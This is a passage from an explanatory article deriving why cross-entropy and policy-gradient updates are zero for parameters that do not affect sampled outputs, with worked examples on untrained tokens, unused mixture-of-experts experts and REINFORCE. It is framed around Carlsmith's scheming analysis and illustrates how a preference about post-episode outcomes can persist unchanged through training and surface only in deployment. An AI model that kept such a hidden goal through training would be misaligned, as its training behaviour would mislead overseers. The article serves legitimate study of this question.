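# Why policy-gradient and cross-entropy updates vanish for parameters that do not affect sampled outputs

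## The claim and the background it needs

Gradient-based training, the standard way to fit a neural network, measures how the training objective responds to a small change in each parameter, then moves each parameter in proportion to that response. A parameter therefore gets an update of exactly zero if small changes to it leave every output probability in the training contexts unchanged and the objective depends on the network only through those probabilities. Two such objectives are next-token cross-entropy, which developers use to train language models to predict text, and expected reward, which policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning are designed to increase.

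The result matters to AI safety because it bears on whether training can remove a goal that concerns only what happens after the training episode. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time within which consequences can affect the training gradients, and holds that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything later. Carlsmith adds that training will still penalize such a goal if it reduces reward within the episode, so whether training removes the goal depends largely on whether the goal changes what the model does in training.

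### From parameters to probabilities

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Given a context, such as the text so far, a language model computes from its parameters one raw score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

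pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k and pₖ is its probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Raising one logit makes its token more likely and all the others less likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would not change them. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over tokens or other actions is called a policy.

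Training also needs a single number to improve. In pretraining, and in supervised fine-tuning on example responses, that number is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. Reinforcement learning instead uses the expected reward, which is the sum of every possible output's reward multiplied by its probability. Training lowers the loss or raises the expected reward, and apart from this difference in sign, the mathematics below is the same for both.

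### The gradient and the chain rule

A derivative measures how much a function's value changes when its input changes slightly. Johnson (2017), in *Derivatives, Backpropagation, and Vectorization*, gives the approximation, which for a parameter θ and a small change ε reads

f(θ + ε) ≈ f(θ) + ε·f′(θ)

The gradient lists one derivative for each of the network's parameters, taken with the others held fixed. Each derivative is a first-order sensitivity, meaning the slope at the parameter's current value, and does not determine the effect of a large change. For example, if a parameter enters a logit only through its square, its derivative is zero when its value is zero, even though moving it to 1 would change the outputs.

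A gradient step on a loss ℓ replaces each parameter θ with θ − α·∂ℓ/∂θ, where the learning rate α is a small positive number. To maximize an expected reward, the minus becomes a plus. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter whose loss derivative is 3 falls by 0.03, and one whose derivative is 0 does not change.

Networks compute their outputs in stages, and the chain rule gives the derivative across several stages as the product of the derivatives at each stage. Backpropagation applies this rule from the objective back to the parameters. At each stage, it multiplies the gradient arriving from upstream by a local gradient, as Nerrise (2026) explains in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*. An example adapted from the same lecture is f = (u + v)·w, where u = −2, v = 5 and w = −4, so f = −12. The derivative of f with respect to w is u + v = 3, and the derivative with respect to u is w = −4. The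 gradient for each input to a product is therefore multiplied by the other input. If u + v were 0, the derivative of the objective with respect to w would also be 0, however steeply the objective depended on f.

### Two factors in every update

Write p(k|s) for the probability of output k in context s, J for the objective and θ for a single parameter. If J depends on the network only through the output probabilities, the chain rule gives

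∂J/∂θ = Σₛ Σₖ [∂J/∂p(k|s)] · [∂p(k|s)/∂θ]

with the sums running over the training contexts and the possible outputs. The factor ∂p(k|s)/∂θ is the response of the outputs to the parameter. The factor ∂J/∂p(k|s) is the signal that training attaches to the outputs, or how much the objective changes as output k becomes more likely. If every response is zero, the sum is zero whatever the signals are. If every signal is zero, the sum is zero whatever the responses are. The formula leaves out terms that act on the parameters directly, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the claim does not cover them.

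Practical algorithms rarely sum over all possible outputs. They take outputs from a dataset, or sample them from the model, and work with log-probabilities. An average over outputs drawn with probability p can replace the full sum because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, and the sampling supplies the factor of p. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) use this version to write the gradients for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a "gradient coefficient" times the gradient of a token's log-probability, averaged over the data. They take this form from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compared training methods by their data source and gradient coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for every token in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. Stanford University's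 *Policy Gradients* describes the reinforcement-learning case as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward".

Either factor can be zero when the other is not. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, a method Wang and colleagues include, samples several responses to a question and trains only on the correct ones. Its coefficient is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so an incorrect response changes no parameters, however strongly they affect the outputs. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto illustrate the opposite case with the cross-entropy gradient of a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of its inputs. For the weight that connects the first input, x₁, to the correct class, the derivative is (P − 1)·x₁, where P is the probability the classifier gives to that class. If P = 0.1, then P − 1 is −0.9, a strong signal, but the weight still gets no update from an example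 where x₁ is 0.

In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) divide the update more finely, into four parts. One is the gradient of the output's likelihood, which carries the training signal back to the weights. The other three are an estimate of how much better the output did than a reference value, a denominator that reweights outputs by their probability under a reference policy, and a mask that switches off some contributions for stability. They fit supervised fine-tuning and the policy-gradient algorithms REINFORCE and PPO into this scheme, and the likelihood gradient is the same in all of them. Changing the reward, the reweighting or the mask therefore changes only the signal that multiplies this gradient. If the gradient is zero for a parameter, the update to that parameter is also zero for any finite signal.

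### A policy with two parameters

A very small model is enough to show the effect. Suppose a policy chooses between action 1 and action 0, and picks action 1 with probability

P(action 1) = sigmoid(a + c·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid is the softmax for two options, one with logit z and the other with logit 0. Each context has a value x, which measures how much better action 1 is than action 0 for outcomes after the episode, which come too late to influence any gradient. Increasing the parameter a makes action 1 more likely in every context. The parameter c is the weight of x in the choice and represents the policy's preference about those later outcomes. A policy with c = 2 leans towards the action that is better for them, one with c = −2 leans towards the worse action, and one with c = 0 does not take them into account.

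Writing p for the probability of action 1, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂a = p(1 − p)

∂p/∂c = p(1 − p)·x

Now let x = 0 in every training context, so that neither action is ever better than the other for what comes later. Then c·x is 0 for any value of c, and the derivative for c is also 0. Let action 1 earn a reward of 1 and action 0 a reward of 0, so the expected reward equals p. Starting from a = 0, p is 0.5 and the derivative for a is 0.25, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a to 0.025. Neither that step nor any later one changes c, because the factor x stays at 0 as a changes. The derivative for c is 0 only because x is exactly 0. With x = 0.1 in training, a = 0 and c = 2, it would be about 0.025, roughly a tenth of the derivative for a, and training would change c.

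Suppose two copies of this policy both have a = 0, but one has c = 2 and the other has c = −2. They behave identically in training, each picking action 1 half the time. In a deployment context with x = 3, the first picks action 1 with probability sigmoid(6), or 99.75%, and the second with probability sigmoid(−6), or 0.25%. Training can still change both probabilities through a. If it had raised a to 2, they would be 99.97% and 1.8%, with c unchanged in both copies.

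### Output-inert and reward-neutral parameters

A parameter is output-inert if small changes to it do not change any output probability in the training contexts. In the model above, c is output-inert when x = 0 throughout training, even though it affects the output probabilities at x = 3.

The term also applies to a direction in parameter space, meaning a change of several parameters together in fixed proportions. Suppose x = 1 in every training context, so that the logit there is a + c. Neither parameter is output-inert, since changing either one alone changes p. But raising c and lowering a by the same amount does not change the logit. Every gradient step moves a and c equally, so the difference between them keeps its starting value throughout training. A policy with a = −2 and c = 2 and another with a = 2 and c = −2 both pick action 1 half the time in training, but at x = 3 they pick it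 with probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, respectively. Training can therefore leave a goal unchanged even when no single parameter is inert.

A parameter is reward-neutral if changing it alters the output probabilities but, to first order, leaves the expected reward unchanged. The table compares the two properties, with a = 0 and c = 2 in every row.

| x in training | Extra reward for action 1 | Response of p to c | Derivative of expected reward for c | Status of c |
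|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | output-inert |
| 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 | reward-neutral |
| 1 in half the contexts, −1 in the other half | 1 | 0.105 and −0.105 | 0 | reward-neutral |
| 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | neither |

When both actions earn the same reward, raising c makes action 1 more likely and action 0 less likely by the same amount, so the effects on expected reward cancel. When x is 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the rest, raising c increases expected reward in one half and decreases it by the same amount in the other.

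Reward-neutrality is easier to lose than output-inertness. If x = 0 in every training context, c is output-inert for all values of a and c and under any reward scheme. If x = 1 in every training context and both actions earn the same, c is reward-neutral only until one action earns more than the other. A change in another parameter can also end neutrality while the rewards stay fixed. In the case where x is 1 or −1, training raises a because action 1 always earns more. If c is still 2 when a reaches 1, the policy picks action 1 about 95% of the time where x = 1 and 27% of the time where x = −1. Raising c would then make action 1 slightly more likely where x = 1 but reduce its probability by more where x = −1, so the derivative for c is about −0.076 and training lowers c. Even while the derivative of the expected reward is exactly zero, a single sampled action can produce a nonzero update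 to a reward-neutral parameter, but never to an output-inert one.

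## Next-token cross-entropy: which parameters get a zero gradient

In next-token training, the training text supplies both the context and the correct next token, so training does not depend on what the model would have written. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero for every output-inert parameter and for some other parameters.

### The gradient at one position

Let zᵥ be the logit of token v and pᵥ its probability. The target yᵥ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

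ℓ = −Σᵥ yᵥ·ln pᵥ = ln Σᵤ exp(zᵤ) − Σᵥ yᵥ·zᵥ

because the targets sum to 1. The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵥ is exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which is pᵥ again, and the derivative of the second sum is yᵥ. Therefore

∂ℓ/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − yᵥ

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened. The derivation in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) also covers targets that are full probability distributions, since it needs only that they sum to 1. For a parameter θ anywhere in the network, the chain rule then gives

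∂ℓ/∂θ = Σᵥ (pᵥ − yᵥ)·∂zᵥ/∂θ

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and token 1 is correct. Then p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Each row below describes a parameter that changes the three logits at the rates in the first column. The second column uses the softmax derivative ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ), which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives. Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

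| Response of the logits | Response of the probabilities | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, −2 | 0, 0.2, −0.2 | 0 |

The parameter in the second row affects only the logit of token 3. Its derivative is 0.1 even if token 3 never occurs in the training text, because raising that logit takes probability away from the correct token. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit.

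### When the sum is zero

The simplest case is a parameter that affects no logit. If the two-action policy learns from recorded actions instead of rewards, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p − y with respect to a and (p − y)·x with respect to c, where y is 1 if the recorded action is action 1 and 0 otherwise. When x = 0, the derivative for c is zero whichever action was recorded. When x = 0.1, a = 0, c = 2 and the recorded action is action 1, the derivative for c is about −0.045, so training raises c.

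A parameter that shifts all logits equally also gets no gradient, as in the third row of the table. Language models with a separate output matrix have parameter directions that do this. The matrix holds one row of weights per token, and a token's logit is the product of its row with the network's final hidden state, so adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits by the same amount. This direction is output-inert in every possible context, including those in deployment, whereas the parameter c is inert only where x = 0.

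The gradient is zero for every parameter if the predicted distribution matches the target. With a single correct token, this would require a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax never reaches with finite logits. The gradient on the correct logit shrinks as the model improves, to −0.001 at a probability of 0.999, but it becomes zero only through rounding. The match can be exact if the target is a distribution with no zeros, such as another model's output distribution.

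Effects can also cancel within a position. In the last row of the table, the parameter moves probability from token 3 to token 2 and leaves token 1 unchanged to first order, so the gradient is zero, but only at that point. Moving the parameter by a full unit would raise the loss from 0.36 to 0.59. If other updates changed the probabilities to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the derivative would become 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04.

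Gradients from different positions can cancel when averaged over a batch. Suppose the same context occurs ten times, followed seven times by token 1, twice by token 2 and once by token 3, and the model predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A parameter that only adds to the logit of token 1 gets a gradient of −0.3 from each of the seven positions followed by token 1 and 0.7 from each of the other three, which sum to zero. The same holds for every other parameter, because the average target equals the prediction. If training updated the model after each position instead, most of these parameters would get a nonzero update at each step.

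Cross-entropy scores tokens from the data, not tokens sampled from the model, so a parameter's gradient depends on how it affects the probability of the training tokens. With a single correct token, the derivative of the loss is exactly minus the derivative of that token's log-probability. A parameter gets no gradient from a position if changing it does not affect this log-probability, even if it affects the probabilities of other tokens. The correct token produces a gradient even if the model would almost never generate it. If its probability is one in a million, the gradient with respect to its logit, p − y, is almost −1, close to the largest possible magnitude, whereas in reinforcement learning an action that rare would hardly ever be sampled and scored.

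### Tokens that never occur in the training text

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens never occur in training. These tokens are a good natural test of the formula because a language model has two vectors for each token, and the formula gives the two vectors different gradients.

A token's input embedding is the vector that enters the network when the token occurs in the context, and its output row is its row in the output matrix. In a model with untied embeddings, these are separate parameters. If a token never appears in the training contexts, no logit depends on its input embedding, so the gradient for that embedding is exactly zero. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) points out that the same is true within each batch, where an embedding gets a gradient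 only if its token appears. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculated in *TIDE* that, in a run of 200 billion tokens with 16,384 tokens per batch, a token that occurs once in every 120 million would get about 1,660 updates to its input embedding. The run has roughly 12 million steps, so the gradient for that embedding is zero at nearly all of them.

The output row takes part at every position. Its gradient, which *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) writes out explicitly, is

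∂ℓ/∂Wᵥ = Σ (pᵥ − yᵥ)·h

where Wᵥ is the row, h is the hidden state and the sum runs over positions. For an absent token, yᵥ is always 0, so each position contributes pᵥ·h. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this from the row, which lowers the token's logit in contexts with similar hidden states. The push weakens as pᵥ falls but never becomes exactly zero. In a model with tied embeddings, one vector serves as both input embedding and output row, so the input embedding of an absent token changes too.

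Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these differences to find such tokens. Earlier work had identified "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that caused garbled or unrelated output when they appeared in a prompt. For models with untied embeddings, Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by the norm (length) of their input embeddings. They expected an embedding without gradients to stay at its usually small starting value, or to shrink towards zero under weight decay, which reduces weights independently of the loss. For tied models, they averaged the output rows of tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows with nearly the same direction. They then prompted each model to repeat the top 2% of candidates, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

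Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in training. The tokenizer's training data also mattered. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo used the same tokenizer with different training data and had more than 170.

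Repeating a token involves both its input embedding and its output row, so the repetition test does not separate the two. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared them directly in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They searched 291 repositories of openly released models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embeddings had norms below 10⁻⁶. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with untied embeddings and in none of the 101 with tied ones. In a sample of 979 of these tokens, 92% still had output rows of fairly normal size, with norms above 0.3 times the vocabulary median.

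They also checked one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, against its training data. None of its 251 near-zero tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus, while every token that did occur had an embedding norm between 0.11 and 0.60. The full run used 5.13 trillion tokens, so the sample alone cannot rule out a few occurrences. The norms are better evidence because 250 of the 251 lay between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², about where weight decay alone would have taken them. Updates of different sizes at different times would be unlikely to leave them so close together.

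Many tokenizers include one token for each of the 256 byte values, but 13 of these values cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so their tokens cannot appear in training text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured the embeddings of byte tokens in four open models. Of the 128 bytes outside the basic ASCII range, exactly those 13 appeared untrained in all four. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, their embedding norms were close to the 0.23 typical of padding rows, which no text can select, while ordinary tokens had a median norm of 0.93. Valid bytes that were missing from the researchers' 540-megabyte text sample had norms in the trained range, presumably because they occurred in the much larger training data.

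Norms are less useful for estimating how often a token occurred. Zhang and colleagues found that in three of the four models, the norm rises with frequency up to a point, then falls for the most common tokens. A commenter on *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post about OpenAI's open-weight model, also objected that the norm mixes many factors, and added that using weight decay to identify unused tokens assumes untied embeddings.

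The output rows of absent tokens show the effect of their shared gradient. Because each position contributes the same hidden state to all of them, scaled only by the token's probability, they move in similar directions. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such rows by at most

1 − λη + η·r²·p

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is the maximum length of the hidden state and p is the highest probability that either token gets at any position. The distance must shrink when r²·p is less than λ. With r = 10 and λ = 0.1, for instance, p has to be below 0.001. The proof does not cover AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, so Lazić and colleagues also trained small tied-embedding models with it on logic problems, withholding 100 tokens. The rows of the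 withheld tokens became much more alike than those of other tokens, even without the penalty when the network normalized its final hidden state. They found similar clustering among the 99 unused tokens of Gemma 3.

MiniCPM5-2B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, is an extreme case, with 478 reserved tokens that all have the same output row. If these rows started out equal, they stayed equal because equal rows give equal logits and probabilities and therefore, by the formula, get equal gradients.

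A model can also handle a token badly for reasons other than missing gradients. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labeled it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this test, 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12% of that of Qwen3.8-27B are glitch tokens, far above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo found. The GlitchPatch percentages do not measure how many tokens went untrained, because a model can miscount the letters of a token it has seen many times.

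An input embedding's gradient stops being zero once its token appears in a batch, but in some models it can then become large enough to cause an overflow that zeroes the whole batch's gradient. In networks such as Mamba, which carry earlier text forward in a running state, Liu and colleagues found that a single near-zero embedding could increase its own gradient by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Training software commonly measures the gradient's overall size by summing the squares of its entries, then scales the entries down if that size is too large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of any entry above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinity, and dividing by infinity sets every entry to zero, even though the derivatives themselves are not zero. This happened on about 20% of steps when they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text. Scaling the gradients of the input embeddings separately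 from those of the other weights solved the problem.

### Experts that the router never selects

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Usually only the few highest-scoring experts process the token. The others contribute nothing to the logits at that position, so their weights get no cross-entropy gradient from it. An expert that the router never selects gets no gradient at all. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) calls these "dead experts" and notes that, without a training signal, they are unlikely to recover on their own.

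Here the cause is the router, not the data, and the router changes during training. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that routers without any correction tend to send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of experts. In a version of OLMoE trained without a correction, most experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer went largely unused. *OLMoE* (2024) describes them as "dead weights" that occupy memory for no benefit. The version with a correction had lower training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens.

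The usual correction is to add a load-balancing term to the loss:

α·N·Σᵢ fᵢ·Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives to that expert, and α sets the term's strength. OLMoE uses α = 0.01. With four experts, one chosen per token, and perfectly even routing, the sum times N is 1. If every token goes to expert 1 and the router's probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the product is 3.88.

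The fractions fᵢ come from a yes-or-no selection, so training treats them as fixed and differentiates only the probabilities. In the uneven example, before multiplying by α, the derivative is about 0.116 for expert 1's score and −0.039 for each of the others, so gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the other three. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) shows that this gradient depends only on the routing statistics and not on what any expert computes. It therefore does not favor the expert that would have predicted a particular token best. The gradient changes the router but not the unused experts' weights, which get a cross-entropy gradient only once the router selects those experts.

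Developers have used such terms since at least *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which reported much worse results without any balancing loss. But the term can pull the router away from the choices that best predict the text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before selection. After each batch, the method raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overloaded ones, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, it gave better predictions and more even loads than the added loss. The bias update uses token counts, not gradients, so it can bring an expert back into use when that expert's cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero.

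## REINFORCE: zero on every sample when log-probabilities do not respond

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which are scored with a reward. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes each parameter in proportion to the reward times the derivative of the log-probability of the model's actions with respect to that parameter. If that derivative is zero for every action in a sample, the parameter gets no update from the sample, however large the reward.

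Williams (1992) described REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the three factors are the learning rate, the return minus an optional baseline, and the score.

### From expected return to a sum of scores

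An episode τ is a sequence of states, actions and rewards: s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂ and so on. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is often a single response. The return R(τ) is the total reward that training credits to the episode. The objective J is the expected return, which sums over all possible episodes:

J = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)

Schaeffer, in *Policy Gradient Theorem*, derives its gradient as follows. A change in a parameter θ changes how likely each episode is, but not the return of a given episode. Therefore

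∂J/∂θ = Σ R(τ)·∂P(τ)/∂θ = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)·∂ln P(τ)/∂θ

As with single outputs, the second form is an average over samples from the policy, so training can estimate it without summing over every possible episode. The probability of an episode is a product:

P(τ) = p(s₁)·Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)·p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy, and the factors written with a small p describe the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

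∂J/∂θ = E[R(τ)·Σₜ ∂ln π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θ]

The derivative ∂ln π(a|s)/∂θ is the score of action a in state s for the parameter θ. The term comes from statistics, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists "score function estimator" and "likelihood ratio method" as other names for REINFORCE. With one sampled episode and a learning rate α, the update is

Δθ = α·R(τ)·Σₜ ∂ln π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θ

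Williams proved that the average of this update is α times the gradient of the expected reward. The derivation moves the derivative inside the average, and *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) lists being able to do this as a condition of the method. The condition holds whenever the number of possible episodes is finite, as it is for a language model with a maximum response length.

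### Why the reward and the environment need no derivative

REINFORCE uses the reward's value but not its derivative. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) contrasts this with the pathwise method, which needs the derivative because it follows a parameter's effect through the sampled value into the reward. In REINFORCE, the action probabilities must be differentiable with respect to the parameters, but the reward need not be differentiable, so a developer can give a reward of 1 to a program that passes its tests and 0 to one that fails.

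The environment can also be unknown. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any differentiable policy, writes the gradient as

∂J/∂θ = Σₛ d(s)·Σₐ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ]·Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and then following the policy. A change in the policy also changes which states it visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of d(s). The effect is already in Q. If opening a door leads to a room full of rewards, for instance, those rewards are part of the value of opening the door.

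Every term in the theorem has ∂π(a|s)/∂θ as a factor, which measures how much the policy changes with the parameter. An output-inert parameter therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, even when early actions have large effects later in the episode.

The derivation, like Williams's proof, assumes that parameters affect the reward only through the model's actions. This assumption would fail if part of the reward depended directly on the network's internal activations. The true gradient would then have an extra term, the average of ∂R/∂θ, which REINFORCE leaves out because it treats R as a constant. A parameter that affected those activations but not the model's actions would still get no update, even though changing it would change the expected reward.

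### The exact zero and the softmax condition

Suppose that the score for θ is zero at every action in a sampled episode. The sum of the scores is then zero, and

Δθ = α·R(τ)·0 = 0

for any finite return. Since this holds for each such episode separately, neither a larger batch nor a different reward function can produce an update from these episodes. An output-inert parameter always meets the condition, because its score is ∂π/∂θ divided by π, and ∂π/∂θ is zero.

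Training software reaches the same result by backpropagation. The code in OpenAI's policy optimization tutorial, *Part 3*, multiplies each action's log-probability by the return of its episode and uses minus the average of these products as the loss. Backpropagation differentiates the log-probabilities and treats the returns as constants. OpenAI warns that this loss does not measure performance. It is useful only because its gradient, on samples from the current policy, is minus the policy gradient.

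For a softmax policy, the score has a simple form. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the parameter changes the logit of action i, and πᵢ the probability of that action. Then

∂ln πᵢ/∂θ = gᵢ − Σⱼ πⱼ·gⱼ

The score for an action is the response of its logit to the parameter minus the probability-weighted average response of all the logits. Sutton and colleagues give this expression for logits that are weighted sums of features, and the chain rule extends it to any network. The score is zero for every action if and only if the parameter shifts all the logits equally. If every score is zero, each logit's response equals the same average. Conversely, an equal shift does not change the probabilities, so every score is zero.

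This applies to weights in every layer. Williams showed that when only the output units are random, backpropagation gives the score of any weight in the network. Language models usually have this structure, with randomness only in the choice of each token.

In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A parameter that raises only the logit of token 1, at a rate of 1, has scores of 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. A second parameter, which raises the logit of token 2 at a rate of 1 and lowers that of token 3 at a rate of 2, has scores of 0, 1 and −2. In next-token training, the second parameter got no gradient when token 1 was correct. In reinforcement learning, it gets no update when the model samples token 1, but it gets one when the model samples token 2 or 3 and the return is not zero. With only two actions, a zero score for one implies a zero score for the other, because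 the scores weighted by their probabilities always sum to zero.

### One update in the two-parameter policy

In the small model, the policy picks action 1 with probability p = sigmoid(a + c·x). Let y be 1 if it picks action 1 and 0 if it picks action 0. The score is y − p for a and (y − p)·x for c. Multiplying the score for c by the reward r and the learning rate α gives the update αr(y − p)x, which Williams derived for a network unit that outputs 1 with a sigmoid probability. In that unit, c is the weight on the input x, and a is the weight on an input that always equals 1.

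Let a = 0 and x = 0, with a reward of 1 for action 1, a reward of 0 for action 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. Then p = 0.5 for any value of c. If the policy samples action 1, the updates are

Δa = 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

Δc = 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0 = 0

If the reward were 100, a would rise by 5 and c would still not move. If the policy samples action 0, neither parameter changes. The reward for action 0 is zero, so a stays the same, but a reward of −1 would raise it by 0.05. No reward would change c. Since the policy samples action 1 half the time, a rises by 0.025 on average, the same as the exact gradient step.

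Now let x = 1 and c = 0, so p is again 0.5. If the policy samples action 1, the score for c is also 0.5, and both parameters rise by 0.05. If c starts at 2 instead, p is 0.88 and both parameters rise by about 0.012, because action 1 was already likely.

Over several steps, scores can also cancel even when none of them is zero. Suppose an episode has two choices, with x = 1 for the first and x = −1 for the second, and a single reward of 1 at the end. With a = c = 0, if the policy picks action 1 both times, the scores for c are 0.5 and −0.5, so c does not change. If it picks action 1 and then action 0, both scores are 0.5, and c rises by 0.1. The parameter c is not output-inert here, and whether its update is zero depends on which actions the policy samples.

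### The same update in language models

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradient for a language model in this form, multiplying one reward for the whole response by the sum of the token scores. Developers usually sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities. The exact ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens, which can become extremely large or small. Zheng and colleagues instead multiply each token's score by that token's own ratio, and show that this is a first-order approximation that works when the ratios are close to 1.

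In tests on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the basic policy gradient with this correction was the most stable method when the responses came from the same version of the policy that training was updating. The correction does not change the zero result, because it multiplies a score of zero by a finite ratio.

In these models, however, the two programs can send the same token to different experts. An expert that helped choose a token during sampling gets no gradient from that token if the training program routes it elsewhere. One version of the Routing Replay technique prevents this by making the training program reuse the experts from sampling.

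### Crediting an action only with later rewards

The updates so far multiply every score by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. This causes a problem in an example from Stanford University's course slides, where a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward. If the robot takes a large step backward and then a small step forward, its total reward is negative. The update then makes the small step forward less likely as well.

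The reward-to-go form credits each action only with the rewards that follow it:

∂J/∂θ = E[Σₜ ∂ln π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θ · (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)]

where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t and r_T is the last reward in the episode. The robot's small step forward now gets a positive weight. Williams mentioned this kind of credit assignment in 1992 but omitted the details, and Sutton and colleagues use the return after each action in their version of REINFORCE.

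Dropping the earlier rewards does not change the average update. The proof, which OpenAI's *Proof for Don’t Let the Past Distract You* gives in full, starts from the average score in a given state:

Σₐ π(a|s)·∂ln π(a|s)/∂θ = Σₐ ∂π(a|s)/∂θ = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy chooses an action, so each multiplies a score that averages to zero. This argument fails for later rewards, which can depend on the action. In the small model with a = 0 and x = 0, the score for a is 0.5 after action 1 and −0.5 after action 0, which averages to zero. But when the reward is 1, the policy always picked action 1, so the score is always 0.5.

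On a single sample, the two forms can give different updates. Suppose the policy makes two choices with a = 0 and x = 0, picks action 1 both times, and earns a reward of 1 for the first choice and 0 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the whole-episode form raises a by 0.1, and half of that increase comes from the second choice, which earned nothing. The reward-to-go form raises a by only 0.05. Both forms leave c unchanged because its score is zero for both choices.

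### Outcomes after the last counted reward

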